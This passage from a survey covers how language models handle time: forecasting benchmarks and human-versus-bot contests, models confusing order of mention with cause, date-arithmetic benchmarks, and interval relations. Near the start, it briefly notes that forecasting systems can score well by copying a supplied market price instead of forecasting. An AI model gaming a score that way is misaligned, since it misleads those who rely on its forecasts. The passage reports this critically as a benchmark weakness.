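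The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the systems answered different questions in 2026, so comparing them requires a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters usually do better in teams. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the matter.

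Another problem is that systems can copy the market's forecast instead of making their own. ForecastBench gives systems the current market price for its market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system could therefore have outscored most of the others on market questions by repeating the price.

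Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a fairer contest. A team of its ten "Pro" forecasters answers the same live questions as a team of the ten best bots, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In the table, 0 means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
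| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

Wilson (2026) reports the summer result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the Pros had won every round by a large margin, but the spring round had already been close. The Pros were more accurate on 64% of that round's 99 shared questions, though many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

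The best individual forecasters are still human. In the summer ranking of bots and Pros together, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Adding more bots to the bot team didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

The best AI systems of late 2026 are about as accurate as teams of expert forecasters on live questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that these systems equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems.

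Metaculus's standard prompt shows how such systems approach a question. It contains a summary of the news, followed by instructions to state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. It also includes a reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time". A forecaster needs this help, unlike a reader of the article about Japan and South Korea.

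### Reading and forecasting in the same models

ForecastQA also allows a direct comparison of reading and forecasting. Jin and colleagues gave the smaller BERT-base the same test questions with different texts and measured the percentage it answered correctly.

| Text supplied | All questions | Yes-no | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 66.2 | 41.5 |
| Ten earlier articles | 55.4 | 67.6 | 41.5 |
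| The gold article | 76.9 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| The sentence that settles the question | 84.4 | 79.9 | 89.5 |

Earlier articles added less than one point, while the article containing the answer added 22 points. About four-fifths of that gain came from questions with four options, where the model could look for one of the options in the article. Even with this article, the model got 23% of questions wrong, so some of its forecasting errors may have been errors in reading comprehension.

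Newer models make much better use of earlier texts. Wang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. They report the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the one-sided Brier score. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

Search improved the scores of all eight models, by 3.4 points on average. Without search, the best model scored 55.0, which suggests that none of the models had learned the outcomes in training. With search, the five leading models scored 57 to 58. The three best were slightly ahead of the market on the 54 questions taken from or matched to the prediction market Polymarket, even though the search tool blocked known prediction-market sites. However, that sample is small, and people or programs that could see the outcomes wrote some of the benchmark's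 questions.

Models that read more pages tended to gain more accuracy from searching. Across the eight models, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.83 with pages read per question, but only 0.24 with accuracy before searching. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. These correlations are rough because they cover only eight models, and page counts don't measure how well a model understood what it read.

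The models made errors of both reading and judgement. Sometimes a model trusted an unofficial report over a newer official statement, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case. Those are partly errors of reading, and the first involves tracking which information is more recent. At other times a model followed a public consensus that proved wrong, which even a perfect reader could do.

On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. Some of these misses were probably bad luck, since even a well-judged forecast of 30% scores worse than a forecast of 50% three times in ten.

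Models with higher general ability also tend to forecast better. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.86 between 24 models' forecasting scores and an index of their results on many public benchmarks. The forecasting scores also correlated strongly with scores on two other forecasting tests. When the paper controlled for general ability, those correlations remained positive but were no longer clearly different from zero. The index covers many abilities, so these results can't show whether better temporal reasoning in particular makes a model a better forecaster.

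### Forecasts that depend on a condition

People often want to forecast what will happen if something else does, sometimes before either event has happened. ESTER's conditional questions are worded similarly, but the passage contains their answers.

A question about what will happen if some event occurs can have two meanings. Alexander gives the example of whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer can be yes even if voting for them does no harm, because a bad economy may be the reason they win and may then continue. The causal question is whether their winning would itself change the economy. Real events can't settle this directly, because the election has only one result.

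Lee and colleagues used simulations, which can be paused and replayed. In the strategy game Freeciv, they stopped eight games after 60 turns and continued each one 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city falls in 300 of the 1,000, the true probability is 30%, and a forecast of 70% is wrong by 40 points whatever happens in any single game. Models received a written report on the game up to turn 60. No training data contained the outcomes, and researchers didn't have to wait for them.

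After a first forecast, the models were given one true fact about a later part of the game and forecast again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. No model beat a simple baseline that ignored the fact and used the frequency of similar events in the other games. The baseline had an advantage because the models hadn't seen those games.

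The causal questions used a simulated epidemic. Models read a report on the first 20 days of an outbreak among 5,000 people, with an added sentence stating that a quarter, half or 90% of them would receive a vaccine on day 21. The models then had to forecast the number of new infections by day 40 or day 60. All 23 models compared did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, so they took at least some account of its effect.

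Without a vaccine, however, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the figures in the report. Lee and colleagues set the models to their lowest reasoning level where possible, so these results probably understate what the models can do.

There is less evidence on conditional questions about the real world. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander spoke to in 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best human forecasters.

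## Whether language models mistake order in time for cause

A system that has to find a cause in a text can take the shortcut of picking whatever came earlier, because causes don't come after their effects and writers often mention them first. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) searched a large collection of text for passages that mention the cause and effect in familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer, close together. The cause came first 60.8% of the time. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that learning to predict the next word encourages the shortcut, because the model may treat the order of a sentence as the order of cause and effect.

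The shortcut fails in this made-up story:

> Maria's café flooded on Tuesday evening. A pipe had burst upstairs that afternoon, and she had painted the front door that morning. The flood was good for business because the neighbours who came to mop up stayed for dinner.

Three different errors are possible here.

| Error | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|
| Taking order of mention for order in time | The flood came before the burst pipe |
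| Taking order in time for cause (the post hoc fallacy) | Painting the door made the pipe burst |
| Answering from general knowledge against the text | The flood was bad for business |

Errors can also combine. If a text mentions a flood before the burst pipe that caused it, a reader who assumes that events happened in the order they are mentioned, and that earlier events cause later ones, would conclude that the flood burst the pipe.

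*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which is about diagnosing faults in cloud computing, separates errors of timing from errors of cause. A model that attributes memory problems that began at 12:15 to a background save that started at 12:20 has the timeline wrong. Naming a cause without adequate support is a separate error, even when the times fit. *Put the World Back* (2026) checks that a claimed cause has an earlier timestamp than its effect, not merely that it appears earlier in the text. A claim that painting the café door caused the pipe to burst would still pass that check, because the painting came first.

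### Llama 2 and 100 invented events

Joshi and colleagues wanted to know whether models can infer causes or only recall causes they have read about. They invented 100 events with names like "event67" and decided which caused which. They used these relations to generate thousands of short texts with statements such as "event67 occurred prior to event71", but none about causes. They then fine-tuned Llama 2, a family of language models from 2023, by training it further on these texts.

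The test compared the probabilities the model assigned to three claims about a pair of events: X causes Y, Y causes X, and neither causes the other. It averaged over several wordings of each claim and measured only the probability of the event number at the end.

In one experiment, all the training statements mentioned the two events in the same order. The table shows the percentage of times the version with 7 billion parameters chose "X causes Y". X is the earlier event and, in the hidden scheme, the cause.

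| Training statements | Test wording "X causes Y" | Test wording "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.6 | 1.9 |
| "Y followed X" | 0 | 100 |

"X preceded Y" and "Y followed X" mean the same thing, but the model had learned only the order in which the numbers appear in the text. After training on "X preceded Y", it preferred "X is caused by Y", which keeps the numbers in the same order but reverses cause and effect. Versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters did no better. The scoring method makes this mistake more likely because it measures which number the model predicts next, without having the model read a statement and answer a question about it.

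Mentioning the events in the opposite order in even 10% of the training statements made the model rely much less on order of mention. With the order fully randomized, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly ruled out the later event as the cause of the earlier one for 76.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But it also committed the post hoc fallacy, choosing "X causes Y" over "X does not cause Y" for 71.3% of pairs, although it had learned only that X came first. With three options, all the sizes tested made this error more often than chance, and larger models made it more often than smaller ones.

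Joshi and colleagues ran this test on pairs that the hidden scheme did link as cause and effect, so the model's conclusions were true, but it inferred them from insufficient evidence. The model also had no way to answer "can't tell". Because the texts were built around chains of causally linked events, two events appearing together was itself weak evidence of a link.

Joshi and colleagues corrected the fallacy by further fine-tuning the model on data that included explicit statements that some events cause others and that some don't. For pairs without such a statement, the model now chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". This answer is more cautious, but it is false for these pairs. The training seems to have replaced one default answer with another, and the experiment can't show whether the model learned when to withhold judgement.

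Although Llama 2 inferred causes from the order of events alone, it failed to infer them from counterfactuals, which do establish causation. Joshi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on statements that Y would not have happened without X. It then chose "X causes Y" for only 28.7% of pairs, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and larger models did no better than chance. The awkward wording of the statements may have contributed to these results.

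### Stories told backwards

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, ran a test closer to reading comprehension, giving models a story in the prompt and no extra training. A language model invented events, the researchers linked them into causal chains, and the model then wrote a story for each chain, with a sentence for every link. In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. Forward stories start with the first cause, here the exhibition. The backward version starts with the fundraiser, which was possible "because of" the wine tasting, and ends with the exhibition. Every cause is still explicit. Using 100 of the stories, researchers who hadn't seen the chains reconstructed them correctly 98% of the time.

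The models then had to answer whether one event caused another, directly or indirectly. GPT-4o did very well on forward stories but was much less accurate on backward ones, where it often mistook the event mentioned earlier for the cause. Its accuracy on backward stories fell further as the chains grew longer. Asking it to reason step by step or giving it worked examples didn't help much.

Another set of stories, all told forwards, contradicted general knowledge. In one, a woman's stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes her happier and so improves her thinking. A model that relies on general knowledge will answer that the job did not make her happier, although in the story it did.

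Yamin and colleagues repeated the test with links from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from the web. They used 100 stories with a link that the model classified as untypical, such as erosion of a stream's banks leading to higher prices, and 100 stories without an untypical link. A language model wrote the sentences for some stories, and others consist of sentences from the web. The table shows accuracy in percent.

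| Sentences | Conflict with general knowledge | Direct question | Step by step | Graph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | no | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Written by a model | yes | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| From the web | no | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| From the web | yes | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

Some answers marked wrong on web sentences may be correct. One story is meant to show that bankruptcy leads to bad credit, then to rejection, then to anger. But the rejection caused by bad credit is a lender turning down a loan, while the angry person in the story is a bully who has suffered personal rejection. A careful reader could reasonably deny that the bankruptcy caused the anger. The score of 52.1% therefore probably overstates how often the model ignored the text.

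These experiments also leave the post hoc fallacy largely untested. In a causal chain, every event is a direct or indirect cause of all the later ones, so a system that always assumed earlier events cause later ones would get a perfect score if it worked out the order correctly. The low scores on backward stories come from models relying on the order in which events are mentioned.

Branching stories are a better test. In one example, heavy rainfall causes both a power cut and flooded streets, which together cause a traffic jam. The power cut comes before the flooding in the text but doesn't cause it. GPT-4o was less accurate on such stories than on simple chains, but the difference was smaller than when stories were told backward or conflicted with general knowledge. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the mistakes came from taking an earlier event to be the cause of a later one.

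### Writing out the causal graph first

The last column of the table shows the remedy that Yamin and colleagues propose. It has three steps:

1. The model reads the story and writes out the whole causal graph, such as "exhibition → tasting → fundraiser".
2. The researchers look up the two events from the question in that graph.
3. If the supposed cause comes before the supposed effect, the answer is yes. The model doesn't see the question.

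With this method, GPT-4o did as well on backward stories as on forward ones, and long chains hurt its performance much less. Its direct answers about backward stories often contradicted its graph, so it could extract the right structure but didn't use it when answering. The gain on backward stories disappeared when the researchers gave it both the graph and the story. Yamin and colleagues suspect that building the graph forces the model to work through the whole story, and that it returns to the shortcut when it sees the story again.

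The format of the graph may explain part of the gain. For the CauseNet stories, the prompt listed the events and required the model to arrange all of them in a single chain. This reveals that the events are all connected, which the direct question doesn't. It also prevents the model from denying a link, which is the mistake that general knowledge encourages. In the branching CauseNet stories, where a single chain can't be the right answer, writing out the graph brought no significant improvement. Writing out the graph is therefore well supported for stories with a single line of causes, but most news reports don't have that structure.

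### "Then" or "so"

In *ExpliCa*, Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025) test more directly whether models can tell order from cause. They wrote or adapted 600 pairs of sentences, joined each pair in both orders with each of "so", "because", "then" and "after", and had 15 English speakers rate how acceptable each resulting sentence was. The highest-rated word counts as correct. The models either rated the same sentences or chose the missing word. These are GPT-4o's scores in percent, grouped by the correct word.

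| Task | so | because | then | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, no examples | 78 | 72 | 72 | 52 |
| Rating, four examples | 83 | 74 | 80 | 75 |
| Missing word, no examples | 16 | 83 | 49 | 76 |
| Missing word, four examples | 44 | 80 | 77 | 74 |

Miliani and colleagues conclude that models tend to confuse temporal relations with causal ones. For GPT-4o, the evidence depends on the task. When it rated sentences after seeing examples, it was almost as accurate on "then" as on "so". When it had to supply the missing word, it did worst on "so", the opposite of what one would expect from a model that sees causes everywhere. (The published instructions for that task offer "thus" instead of "so", which may have lowered the score.)

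People don't separate temporal and causal relations perfectly either. *LLMs Struggle on Explicit Causality in Italian*, by Bondielli, Miliani and colleagues, breaks down the ratings and reuses them for a translated version of the dataset. Of 400 items the researchers intended as purely temporal, the raters preferred "so" or "because" for 48. A model that agreed with the researchers on those items would lose points.

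### Reasoning models and the newest evidence

Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Bondielli and colleagues tested a small version of one, DeepSeek-R1, on the Italian sentences. Its accuracy improved sharply when it was free to reason first, and it came close to the much larger GPT models, although none of those reached 70%. Yamin and colleagues had found little benefit from asking GPT-4o to reason step by step. Training a model to reason may therefore help more than prompting it to, but the tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

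Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, come closer to repeating the test of word order. They had nine models, including the reasoning models o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek R1, write out the steps between causes and effects mentioned in online debates about climate change. They then asked each model about every step in two ways, "Does X cause Y?" and "Is Y caused by X?" These mean the same thing, so the answers should match.

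For steps in their original direction, the two measures of disagreement (0 means perfect agreement) ranged from 0.09 to 0.24 across models and datasets. For reversed steps, such as whether ocean acidification causes CO2 emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. The models also accepted about half of the reversed steps as causal. Allein and colleagues point out that some of these answers are reasonable, because causes in the climate can run both ways. For example, melting ice leads to warming, and warming melts more ice. Better evidence of a shortcut is that the models' answers changed when only the wording did. But the models had no story to read, so the results don't measure how well they follow a story.

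How far the 2024 findings apply today depends on the error. The broadest evidence is for reliance on **order of mention**, which RoBERTa showed on TORQUE and Llama 2 and GPT-4o showed in the experiments above. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) also found that some models did significantly worse when a text mentioned the effect before the cause, especially if the causal link was implicit. The evidence is weaker for 2026 models. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6-Luna and three other models were less accurate about the order of events when the text mentioned the later one first, but the drop in accuracy wasn't significant once the analysis controlled for other differences between the pairs.

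Models probably answer from general knowledge less often than they used to. On METER, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost as good as people at finding causes that general knowledge doesn't suggest. But these causes were only unfamiliar, while those in Yamin and colleagues' hardest stories contradicted what the model had learned in training.

There is least evidence, either way, about whether language models commit the post hoc fallacy. Joshi and colleagues tested for it directly, but they used models from 2023 and trained them on invented statements, which is a different task from reading a passage. Those models' error rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, and so is the finding that larger models erred more. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) found that larger models accept causal explanations too readily, but attributed this to similar wording rather than to order in time. Among the models that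 Bondielli and colleagues tested, the largest had the weakest bias towards causal answers. A more direct test would use passages in which only some of the earlier events are causes, and would let the model answer that the text doesn't settle the question.

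## Durations, frequencies and date calculations

The order of two events doesn't determine how far apart they were, how long each lasted or how often such events happen. Answering those questions requires either common sense about everyday life or a calculation.

| Question | Example | Answer | What a system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long? | How long does it take someone to walk to the office? | 15 or 20 minutes, not 10 seconds or 20 hours | A sense of what is plausible |
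| How often? | How often do people visit the dentist? | Once or twice a year, not every hour | Knowledge of habits |
| At what usual time? | When do most people eat breakfast? | In the morning | Knowledge of daily routines |
| What date? | A driving licence expires on 18 May 2017, and the holder can renew it 117 days early. What is the earliest date for renewal? | 21 January 2017 | A calculation with months of different lengths |

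The walk example comes from TimeDial, a 2021 dataset of conversations, and the licence example comes from Test of Time, a 2024 benchmark for language models. The other two examples are made up.

The licence question has exactly one correct answer, whereas common-sense questions usually allow a range. The answer is 117 days before 18 May. Counting back, it takes 18 days to reach 30 April, 30 more to reach 31 March, 31 more to reach 28 February and 28 more to reach 31 January. That makes 107 days, and the remaining ten lead to 21 January.

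### Common sense: MC-TACO and TimeDial

MC-TACO (2019) is an early dataset for common sense about time. The paper's title gives a typical example, that "going on a vacation" takes longer than "going for a walk". Each question is about a single sentence, so a system has little context.

*TIMEDIAL* (Qin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses longer contexts. Each of its 1,104 items is a conversation with one time expression blanked out, and a system has to find the two correct options among four. In one conversation, a customer wants a house for six weeks, but the agent will only rent it for two months. The customer replies, "My holiday is only ___", and adds that a brother's family could take the house for the other two weeks. "Six weeks" and "45 days" fit, while "two months" and "six decades" don't.

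In the conversation benchmark by Qin and colleagues, annotators had to build wrong options, such as "two months", from a time phrase or number in the conversation whenever they could. These options mislead systems that copy a phrase from the conversation. A system solves an item only if its two top-ranked options are both right, which random guessing achieves one time in six. In 2021, the best model scored 23 percentage points below people. In a sample of 100 items, Qin and colleagues judged that 60 mainly required general common sense, 24 a comparison of times and only 5 arithmetic.

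### TimeBench and TRAM

Once language models could attempt many tasks without special training, researchers gathered temporal tasks into larger collections. TimeBench and TRAM, both published in 2024, each combine ten datasets. TimeBench's tasks range from estimating how long an event lasts to building a timeline, and Piryani and colleagues note that it also includes questions about the future. It separates symbolic tasks, such as date arithmetic, from those that depend only on understanding language about time. TRAM covers topics including order, frequency, duration and arithmetic. Abbood and colleagues report that an earlier classification found 19 of TRAM's 38 tasks to involve mathematics.

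Such breadth makes an overall score hard to interpret, because a model can gain points by estimating how long a walk takes, subtracting dates or remembering when something happened. Test of Time is designed to exclude remembered facts and test the other skills separately.

### Test of Time: facts about invented entities

*Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a list of Chelsea's football coaches. Graham Potter is listed next to Mauricio Pochettino, but Frank Lampard returned for a second spell between them. Asked who came before Pochettino, Gemini Advanced correctly answered Lampard, but it gave Potter's code when the names were replaced with codes such as E4 and E5. The model may have memorized the right answer instead of working it out from the dates. One example can't establish this, but it shows why results for famous people are ambiguous.

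The **semantic part** of Test of Time uses only codes. Fatemi and colleagues created its 2,800 questions as follows:

1. **Generate a graph.** A program creates a network of 5 to 30 entities, using one of six methods. A seventh type of graph consists of extracts from Wikidata with the names removed.
2. **Add dated facts.** Each link receives between one and three relations, each with a start and an end. A fact might be that E59 was the R20 of E6 from 1950 to 1955.
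3. **Choose a question.** There are eight types, including who held a relation in a given year, who held it immediately before someone else, and how long it lasted. The program keeps drawing graphs and facts until it finds one that allows a valid question of the chosen type.
4. **Arrange the facts.** The program lists them in one of five orders, including a random one.

A model can't have learned in training that E59 was the R20 of E6, so it has to use the facts in the prompt. The questions still involve some arithmetic, such as subtracting one year from another to find how long a relation lasted.

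The 1,850 questions in the **arithmetic part** resemble everyday problems. Fifteen annotators suggested questions, and the researchers turned these into templates that a program can fill with new values. The seven categories include adding or subtracting days, comparing dates, converting time zones and finding a free slot for a meeting. (Piryani and colleagues list Test of Time as 1,800 synthetic questions, which combines the size of the arithmetic part with the origin of the semantic one.)

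### Many facts, and facts in an awkward order

Fatemi and colleagues tested models that are now old, but their experiments show which features made problems hard. The table gives percent accuracy on the semantic part, sorted by the average number of facts in the graph.

| Type of graph | Facts | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata extract without names | 25 | 68.8 | 92.0 | 87.5 |
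| Star (one central entity) | 34 | 59.5 | 80.3 | 74.3 |
| Scale-free | 53 | 58.8 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Barabási–Albert | 144 | 48.5 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 316 | 42.3 | 48.8 | 60.5 |
| Stochastic block | 368 | 42.0 | 50.8 | 57.8 |
| Complete (all entities linked) | 620 | 34.0 | 40.3 | 52.5 |

Fatemi and colleagues conclude that a graph's structure matters as well as its size, on the grounds that models did slightly better on scale-free graphs than on stars, even though the scale-free graphs had more facts. But only Gemini did better, by 1.5 points, and the other models were more accurate on stars. With 400 questions per graph type, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Accuracy falls almost perfectly in step with the rise in the number of facts, so these results don't show that structure has an effect of its own.

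The order of the facts had a clearer effect, though not on every model. These are the percentages of correct answers for each order:

| Order of facts | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.7 | 60.7 | 63.0 |
| By start date, then relation | 47.7 | 60.5 | 64.6 |
| By start date, then target entity | 49.1 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| By relation, then start date | 54.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
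| By target entity, then start date | 73.6 | 62.6 | 75.0 |

In the question "Immediately before E59, which entity was the R20 of E6?", the target is E6. Sorting by target puts all the facts about E6 together, in order of date, so the model has less searching and sorting to do. This raised Claude's accuracy by 28 points and Gemini's by 12 compared with a random order. Fatemi and colleagues write that it was consistently the best order, but GPT-4 did better when they sorted the facts by relation. Putting the whole list in order of date barely helped any of the models. They seem to have had more trouble collecting the relevant facts than comparing the dates.

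Questions that required a complete list in the right order were the hardest, with scores from 24% to 36%. All three models scored about 90% when they only had to find when a relation began or ended.

In the arithmetic part, time zones were easiest and durations hardest. GPT-4 scored 88% on time zones and 16% on durations. In one duration question, Stella was born on 16 December 1999 and William on 3 October 2000, and the model has to work out how old Stella was in days when William was 400 days old. She is 292 days older, so the answer is 692. Forgetting that 2000 was a leap year gives 691. Between a fifth and a quarter of GPT-4's and Gemini's wrong answers on durations were within a day of the right one. The models also sometimes counted in the wrong direction, giving four months instead of eight for the time from February to October.

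### Scores from late 2025 and 2026

The newest published scores come from small models or from models that are no longer the strongest.

| Collection | Published | Model and setting | Score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeDial | November 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92.9 |
| TRAM, multiple choice | November 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 95.2 |
| TRAM, short answers | November 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.0 |
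| Test of Time, semantic | February 2026 | GPT-5-chat, all facts in the prompt | 84.5 |
| Test of Time, semantic | February 2026 | GPT-5-chat with a retrieval agent | 99.0 |
| Test of Time, arithmetic | November 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model | 63.3 |

The TimeDial and TRAM scores are from *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), which reran older tests on seven models. Even a small model nearly saturates TimeDial and the multiple-choice version of TRAM. No recent scores were found for MC-TACO or TimeBench.

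TRAM's short-answer version looks much harder than its multiple-choice version, possibly in part because of the answer format. GPT-5 nano scored 89.4% on multiple choice and 43.6% on short answers, while Gemma 2 9B, an older model, scored 40.2% and 64.9%. Each model probably had trouble with the answer format of one version, since Gemma is unlikely to be worse than GPT-5 nano at choosing the right answer but much better at producing it.

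Test of Time has the same problem. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* reports scores from 5.5% to 66.9% on it, and explains that the official scoring program rejects answers with a missing field or the wrong layout. In *BeDiscovER* (2025), the source of the arithmetic score in the table, DeepSeek-R1 got only 10.0% of scheduling questions right, while a much smaller model trained on its outputs got 71.6%. If DeepSeek-R1 had matched the smaller model on scheduling, its overall score would have been about 72% instead of 63.3%. Durations were hard for both models, at 22.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 32.5% for the smaller one. By these scores, the arithmetic part is not saturated, but they are a poor guide to how well current models calculate.

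Answers can become better formatted without becoming more accurate. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* also introduces a new benchmark on the rules of clocks and calendars. When the clocks go forward at 2 am, for example, one minute after 1:59 is 3:00. When the researchers added instructions on the format and the rules to the prompt, the share of Phi-4's answers with a valid format rose from 74.6% to 97.8% on one set of questions, but the share of correct answers fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. On another set, both rose. GPT-5 nano got 73.2% of that second set right without the extra instructions, which is another reason to doubt that its 32.0% on Test of Time reflects its ability with dates.

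### Tools that sort the facts

The two scores for GPT-5-chat on the semantic part of Test of Time show how much tools can help. In *REMem*, Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026) first gave models the entire list of facts, often hundreds of them. GPT-5-chat did well on most types of question, but correctly answered only 58.0% of those that asked it to put entities in chronological order.

Shu and colleagues then stored the facts with their dates in a graph and let a model search it step by step. The search tools can select facts about one entity, keep those from a given period, sort them and return the first few. With these tools, the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini improved from 79.7% to 93.1% overall, and from 46.3% to 92.9% on ordering entities. GPT-5-chat reached 99.0%.

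The semantic part is therefore nearly saturated for a model with suitable tools. But the tools now do some of the work that the questions were meant to test. They select the facts about one entity and sort them by date, which had helped Claude so much in 2024, when the researchers did it in advance. With the tools, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy at counting how many entities held a relation during a period fell from 76.3% to 71.4%.

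A system can also find the right dates but miscalculate the time between them. *SAGE* (2026) describes a memory system that retrieved two events, from 10 and 24 January, but the language model using it answered that they were 25 days apart instead of 14. Of the system's 22 errors on a set of temporal questions, 12 involved missing evidence, 7 were about durations and 3 were about order or words such as "first".

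### Time Puzzles: finding every date that fits

A question may require both looking up facts and calculating with dates. *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (Wang and Dong, January 2026) presents a test of this kind. Each puzzle is a list of clues, and the answer is every date that fits all of them.

A program generates each puzzle by choosing a hidden date and picking clues that are true of it. One clue refers to one of 50 historical events, which a model may have to look up. The others come from different categories, such as the season, the day of the week or the animal of the Chinese zodiac, and the program balances clues about the year, the month and the day. It then finds every date that satisfies the clues and keeps the puzzle if it has the desired number of solutions. The dataset has 600 puzzles, 100 for each number of solutions from one to six.

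Here is a small puzzle made from the same types of clue, with a presidency as the fact to look up:

| Clue | Dates still possible |
|---|---|
| Barack Obama was US president | About 2,900 days, from January 2009 to January 2017 |
| It was a leap year | 732 days, in 2012 and 2016 |
| It was spring (March to May) | 184 days |
| It was the last day of the month | 6 days |
| It was a Thursday | 31 May 2012 and 31 March 2016 |

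Wang and Dong describe the reasoning as iterative because a solver has to propose dates, check them and narrow down the list. A solver who stops at the first date that fits will give only 31 May 2012. That answer scores 0.67 on F1 but 0 on exact match, which is Wang and Dong's main measure.

They made a second version of each puzzle that states the relevant dates. In the example, the first clue would give the start and end of Obama's presidency. The table shows the exact-match percentage for models without tools.

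| Model | Original clues | Dates spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.2 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.8 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 9.3 | 41.8 |

The calendar problem is the same in both versions, so many of the errors on the original puzzles must have come from not knowing a date. When given the dates, GPT-5 solved more than five in six puzzles without tools. One of the researchers, using a web browser, solved an estimated 80% of the original puzzles in a sample of only 30, so the comparison is rough.

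Reasoning before answering helped somewhat. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 36.7% on the original puzzles in its reasoning mode and 30.5% without it. Adding detailed instructions on how to solve the puzzles lowered GPT-5's score from 55.3% to 47.3%.

**Web search** raised the scores of the six models tested with it, but they nearly always scored even higher with the dates spelled out. Only GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did their own searches. The other four received the text of pages that the GPT models had cited, so their scores measure only how well they used search results.

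Running code had mixed effects. In principle, a short program could solve the example by checking every day of Obama's presidency, but it would still need the right dates for the presidency. Running code lowered GPT-5's score on the original puzzles, with or without search. It helped GPT-4.1 when the model also had search results, but GPT-4.1 still scored lower than it did with the dates spelled out. Wang and Dong don't explain GPT-5's drop. They required the models to run code on every puzzle, and when they combined code with search, they supplied search results from an earlier run. A model that could switch freely between searching and calculating might do better.

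These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and no results for newer models were found. The program can generate new puzzles, so a new test wouldn't have to reuse the published ones. GPT-5 scored 50.1% on 600 new puzzles that Wang and Dong generated, about five points lower than on the originals, so small differences between models tested on different sets mean little.

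## Interval relations and the timeline of a whole story

A reader can order two dated events by comparing their dates. But most stories contain few dates and place events relative to one another ("by the time she arrived", "two days after the interview"). To build the whole timeline, a reader has to infer many unstated relations from the stated ones.

### Combining two relations

In Allen's terms, one interval meets another when it ends at the moment the other starts. If A meets B and B meets C, then A is before C, because B takes up some time between them. Logicians call this step "composition".

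The relations between A and B and between B and C often leave several possible relations between A and C. If A lasts from 1 to 10 March and B from 5 to 15 March, A overlaps B. If B also overlaps C, then C starts between 5 and 15 March and ends after B does. A overlaps C if C starts on 8 March, meets C if it starts on 10 March, and is before C if it starts on 12 March.

| A to B | B to C | Possible relations of A to C |
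|---|---|---|
| meets | meets | before |
| during | before | before |
| overlaps | overlaps | before, meets, overlaps |
| overlaps | during | overlaps, starts, during |
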